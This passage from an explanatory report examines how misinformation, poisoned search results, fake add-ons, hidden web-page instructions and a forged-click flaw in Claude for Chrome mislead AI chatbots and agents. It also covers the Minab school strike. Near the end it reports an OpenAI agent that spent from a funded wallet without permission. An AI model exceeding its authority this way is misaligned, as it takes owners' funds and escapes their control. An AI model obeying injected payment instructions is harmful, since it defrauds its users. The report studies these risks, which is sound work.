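With only ten claims, the results also vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, at 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. If 300 answers were independent, the margin of error around a rate of 30% would be about five percentage points. But a claim that misleads one chatbot may well mislead the others, and if the effective sample size were only ten, the margin would be about 28 points. The true margin is somewhere between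 the two. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, which is too close to 35% to show an improvement.

Scores for individual chatbots are based on even less data. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in 47%. Each chatbot gave 30 answers, so Claude's 10% is three answers.

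The most common criticism is that NewsGuard selects its questions. Every question is about a falsehood that is already spreading, and a third are written as if by a user trying to produce propaganda. The audits therefore estimate how often a chatbot fails when asked about such falsehoods, but they can't show how often it fails in ordinary use, which also depends on how rarely people ask about them. NewsGuard's business also benefits if false information looks like a serious problem.

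A later test dropped the malicious questions and added a comparison with search engines. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026. The chatbots clearly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

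Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that AI chatbots failed to challenge a false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). On 18 of 120 search pages (15%), the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. Both measures are lenient, because a muddled chatbot answer did not count as a complete failure and a search page passed if a single relevant link was sound. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a current chatbot can do better than the raw search results on the same question.

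The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links.

Chatbots also seem to reject false stories more often when somebody has published a correction. Abu-Fadel reports on research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, which would explain part of the gap. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

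### Content networks apparently aimed at AI systems

Some publishers seem to write mainly for machines. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how such sites were filtered out of a language model's training data, cites investigators who inferred from the network's behaviour that its main aim was to flood AI training data rather than reach human readers. People call this tactic "LLM grooming".

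Audit results differ on how well the tactic works, which can't be inferred from the number of articles. A NewsGuard audit in early 2025, also cited in *TildeOpen LLM*, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. A few months later, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting refusals as failures.

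*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less disinformation. From Manchester and Bern, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories. UTS (2025), an Australian university, quotes the study as finding that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

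Alyukov and colleagues argue that such references can come from "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little. When a chatbot searches for an obscure claim, the propaganda sites may be the only ones that discuss it. If so, the network's success would depend more on its choice of subjects than on its enormous output.

Both sets of tests were small, and their different questions could explain much of the difference in results. NewsGuard starts from stories that the network is known to have spread, which are the most likely to fall into a data void. Alyukov and colleagues call their own analysis small-scale, and its 13 questions could easily have missed the worst cases. The data void explanation does fit Wack's research, which NPR reports found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

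If that explanation is right, a fraudster doesn't need 3.6 million articles, because a single page could fill the void around Northgate's bank details.

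## Reported incidents

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 to a scam. He wanted a program to trade on a site that had no official interface for programs, and fraudsters had published documentation for a fake one. Cases like his can show that bad input has led to loss outside a laboratory. In other cases, researchers have demonstrated a weakness but nobody has shown a loss. In the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, the deaths are confirmed but AI's role is disputed.

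### The trader's wallet

The trader, who posts on X as r_ocky.eth, described his loss there on 21 November 2024 and published the chat history. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) archived both and retraced the conversation. He asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, then a harmless general script for the right one, Solana. It added a web address that fraudsters controlled only after he specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun. The new script sent that address his private key, the secret code that controls a wallet. The script contained errors, and he needed several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT before it ran. Within 30 minutes somebody had emptied the wallet.

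The user had a fair chance to notice that the script would send his private key to an outside service. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a comment in the code marked the data to be sent, and the key came right after it. He also used his main wallet instead of a test one, and later wrote that mistakes are easy to make in a hurry. ChatGPT could also have caught the problem, since sending a private key to an outside service is a basic security error.

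Checking other sites might not have helped, because the fraudsters had spread their documentation across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium. A careful reader could have found all four in agreement. GitHub quickly removed the repository that the trader reported, but Chen, Saba and colleagues found the operation still running in August 2025 at a nearly identical address.

This harm is confirmed. The $2,500 figure comes from the trader, but the code appears in the chat log, and the transfers are public on the blockchain. Azuma (2024) reports in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* that he traced the money to an address that had collected more than $100,000 in apparently stolen funds.

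Accounts differ on how the fraudulent address got into ChatGPT's answer. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, blamed poisoned training data. But the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests a web search, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. Dong and colleagues also attribute the code to a GitHub page that a search returned.

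The dates suggest that the model found the address through a search rather than learning it in training. Yu Xian noted that the fraudulent domain was only two months old, so it dates from about September 2024. Chen, Saba and colleagues give training cutoffs before August 2024 for the models they first tested, including GPT-4o, so those models couldn't have learned the address in training. This isn't conclusive, because the trader may have used a different version of the model.

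The remedy depends on whether ChatGPT found the scam address through search or learned it in training. A search engine can remove a page from its index, but a model that learned the address in training may repeat it after the site is gone. ChatGPT only wrote the code and the trader ran it, so this was not an agent acting alone.

### Fake add-ons for an AI code editor

In 2025, a blockchain developer from Russia lost about $500,000 after installing a fake add-on for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, according to ITC.ua's *A blockchain developer from russia lost $500k in crypto*. He wanted a tool that colours code in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The attackers had copied the genuine add-on's description, and their version ranked above the genuine one in the store's search results.

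The fake had fewer downloads than the genuine one, 54,000 against 61,000, but it was last updated on 15 June, and the genuine one on 30 May. The store's ranking favoured recent updates, although a recent date on a listing, as on a web page, shows only that somebody changed something.

Zak Cole, an Ethereum core developer, reported a similar theft that August. Cointelegraph's *Ethereum core dev's crypto wallet drained by malicious AI extension* describes a Solidity add-on for Cursor with a professional icon and more than 54,000 downloads. The add-on read the file where Cole kept his private key and sent the key to the attacker, who had access to the wallet for three days before draining it. The similar name and download count suggest that the same campaign may have been behind both thefts.

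Both harms are confirmed, though the evidence comes largely from the victims' accounts. In each case a person, not an AI, searched the store, chose the add-on and installed it. The cases are relevant because an agent searching the same store would have received the same ranking, and in laboratory tests some models readily supplied install commands for made-up add-ons. The store was in the best position to check, since it could have compared a new listing with the original.

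### Attempts and demonstrations against agents

By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Khodayari and colleagues' count of injections on the web had no category for redirected payments.

A web page that instructs AI agents to make a payment is good evidence of what its author wanted, but it doesn't establish that any agent paid, so the case is at most a demonstrated weakness. To confirm a loss, an investigator would need the agent's record of reading the page and a matching transfer.

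The same month, Manifold Security demonstrated a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). If the user had switched on "Act without asking", Claude would do so silently.

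The bad input was a false signal that the user had asked for something. Ordinary software accepted it, so training the model to resist instructions in web pages would not have helped. Anthropic could have added a check that the user had made the click, and users could have kept the setting that requires their approval before the agent acts. Manifold showed that the attack was possible, but not that anyone had lost data to it.

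None of these cases shows an agent paying a fraudster, installing malware or leaking a real user's data without human involvement. The incidents involving Meta's customer-support agents, mentioned earlier, may come closer.

The lack of a clear public case is weak evidence that these agents are safe. A company that loses money because a page misled its agent has little reason to announce it, and may not know which page was responsible unless it kept a record of what the agent read.

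### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. Accounts of the cause therefore rest mostly on unnamed officials, and President Trump has said he doesn't think the US was responsible.

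The bad input was an outdated label from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had listed the school building as a military target because it once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Between 2013 and 2016, the school became separate from the base, with its own fence, playgrounds and brightly coloured walls.

The US military had several chances to correct the label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an analyst's note and later reviews of the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources on the warnings. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual final review.

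| When | Chance to correct the label | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An analyst flagged changes at the site | The note stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Later | Staff reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the database |
| Before the strike | Officials received repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence | Senior officials ignored them |
| Last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers would normally have checked the target again | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images |

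The Pentagon keeps separate "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which could also have exposed the mistake. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the office that updated them, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped the updates.

Accounts of the cause differ on what AI contributed. The US military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets for people to approve. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the changes in the images or failed to record the school in the database. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have revealed the school, so more use of AI might have prevented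 the strike.

Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. According to Bloomberg's account of the unreleased inquiry, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the failures included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and shortened targeting times. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven apparently adopted the wrong label, which then went through the process without verification. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigators named dependence on AI in choosing targets as one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and out-of-date satellite images.

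The role of Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People created the label and failed to correct it, and fast software may then have passed it on and left less time for review. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether a slower process would have caught the error, but there is reason to doubt it because earlier reviews had missed it.

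The Minab case is relevant because a trusted official database held an outdated record and the correction was in another system, though none of these reports describes an unsupervised agent. Human approval gave little protection because reviewers who relied on the same outdated information had little reason to question the target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who or what made the decision.

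### The limits of incident reports

A single well-documented incident can prove that a chain of failures is possible and can show which checks failed, but not how often the chain occurs, because nobody knows how many similar requests ended safely. Estimating that rate in the trader's case would require counting everyone who asked ChatGPT for trading code and checking what they received.

Chen, Saba and colleagues tested whether the trader's case was an anomaly. They had AI models write realistic coding requests based on the pages of known scam sites, then gave the requests to four models, sometimes the same ones that had written them, without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting code contained a malicious address. This shows that models can learn scam addresses in training, though the one in the trader's case probably came from a search.

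The researchers then kept 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven newer models, which failed on 12.9% to 47.3% of them. The newer models look far worse only because they were tested on requests selected for causing failures. Neither result measures how often models fail on ordinary coding requests, since both sets of requests started from scams.

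Reports also favour losses that are dramatic or easy to trace. Let $s$ be the share of incidents that involve a large loss, and let $r_L$ and $r_S$ be the probabilities that a large and a small loss become public. The share of public reports that involve a large loss is then

$$\frac{s\,r_L}{s\,r_L+(1-s)\,r_S}$$

Suppose agents cause ten losses of £500,000 and 1,000 losses of £40 in a year, and that 80% of the large losses and 1% of the small ones become public. Readers would hear of eight large losses and ten small ones. Large losses would make up 44% of the reports but only 1% of the incidents, although they would account for 99% of the money lost.

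Cryptocurrency is probably overrepresented for a similar reason. A drained wallet is obvious to its owner, the transfers are public, and victims often post about them within hours.

Headlines can add to the distortion. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was updating a trading app in June 2026. It failed to get free tokens for a test network, so it used a funded wallet without permission to pay the test fees. The tokens had little real-world value. The model exceeded its authority, but no false page or hidden instruction led it to do so, so a count of agents misled by bad inputs should exclude this case.

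Incident databases have the same problems when they rely on press coverage. *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) is an entry in an automated monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to its AI-generated summary, Maven's recommendations led to civilian casualties, including in the school bombing. The entry appeared about a month after Albergotti's sources had blamed human analysts. The OECD warns that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views, but anyone who only counted entries would record a disputed cause as settled.

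Incidents are most likely to go unreported when nobody recognises them as incidents. If the furniture maker's agent sent £4,200 to a fraudster, Northgate would eventually ask for its money and somebody would investigate. But if the agent reported the wrong quarter's revenue for Halden Forest, the furniture maker might lose money on the contract and attribute the loss to the timber market rather than the agent's error.
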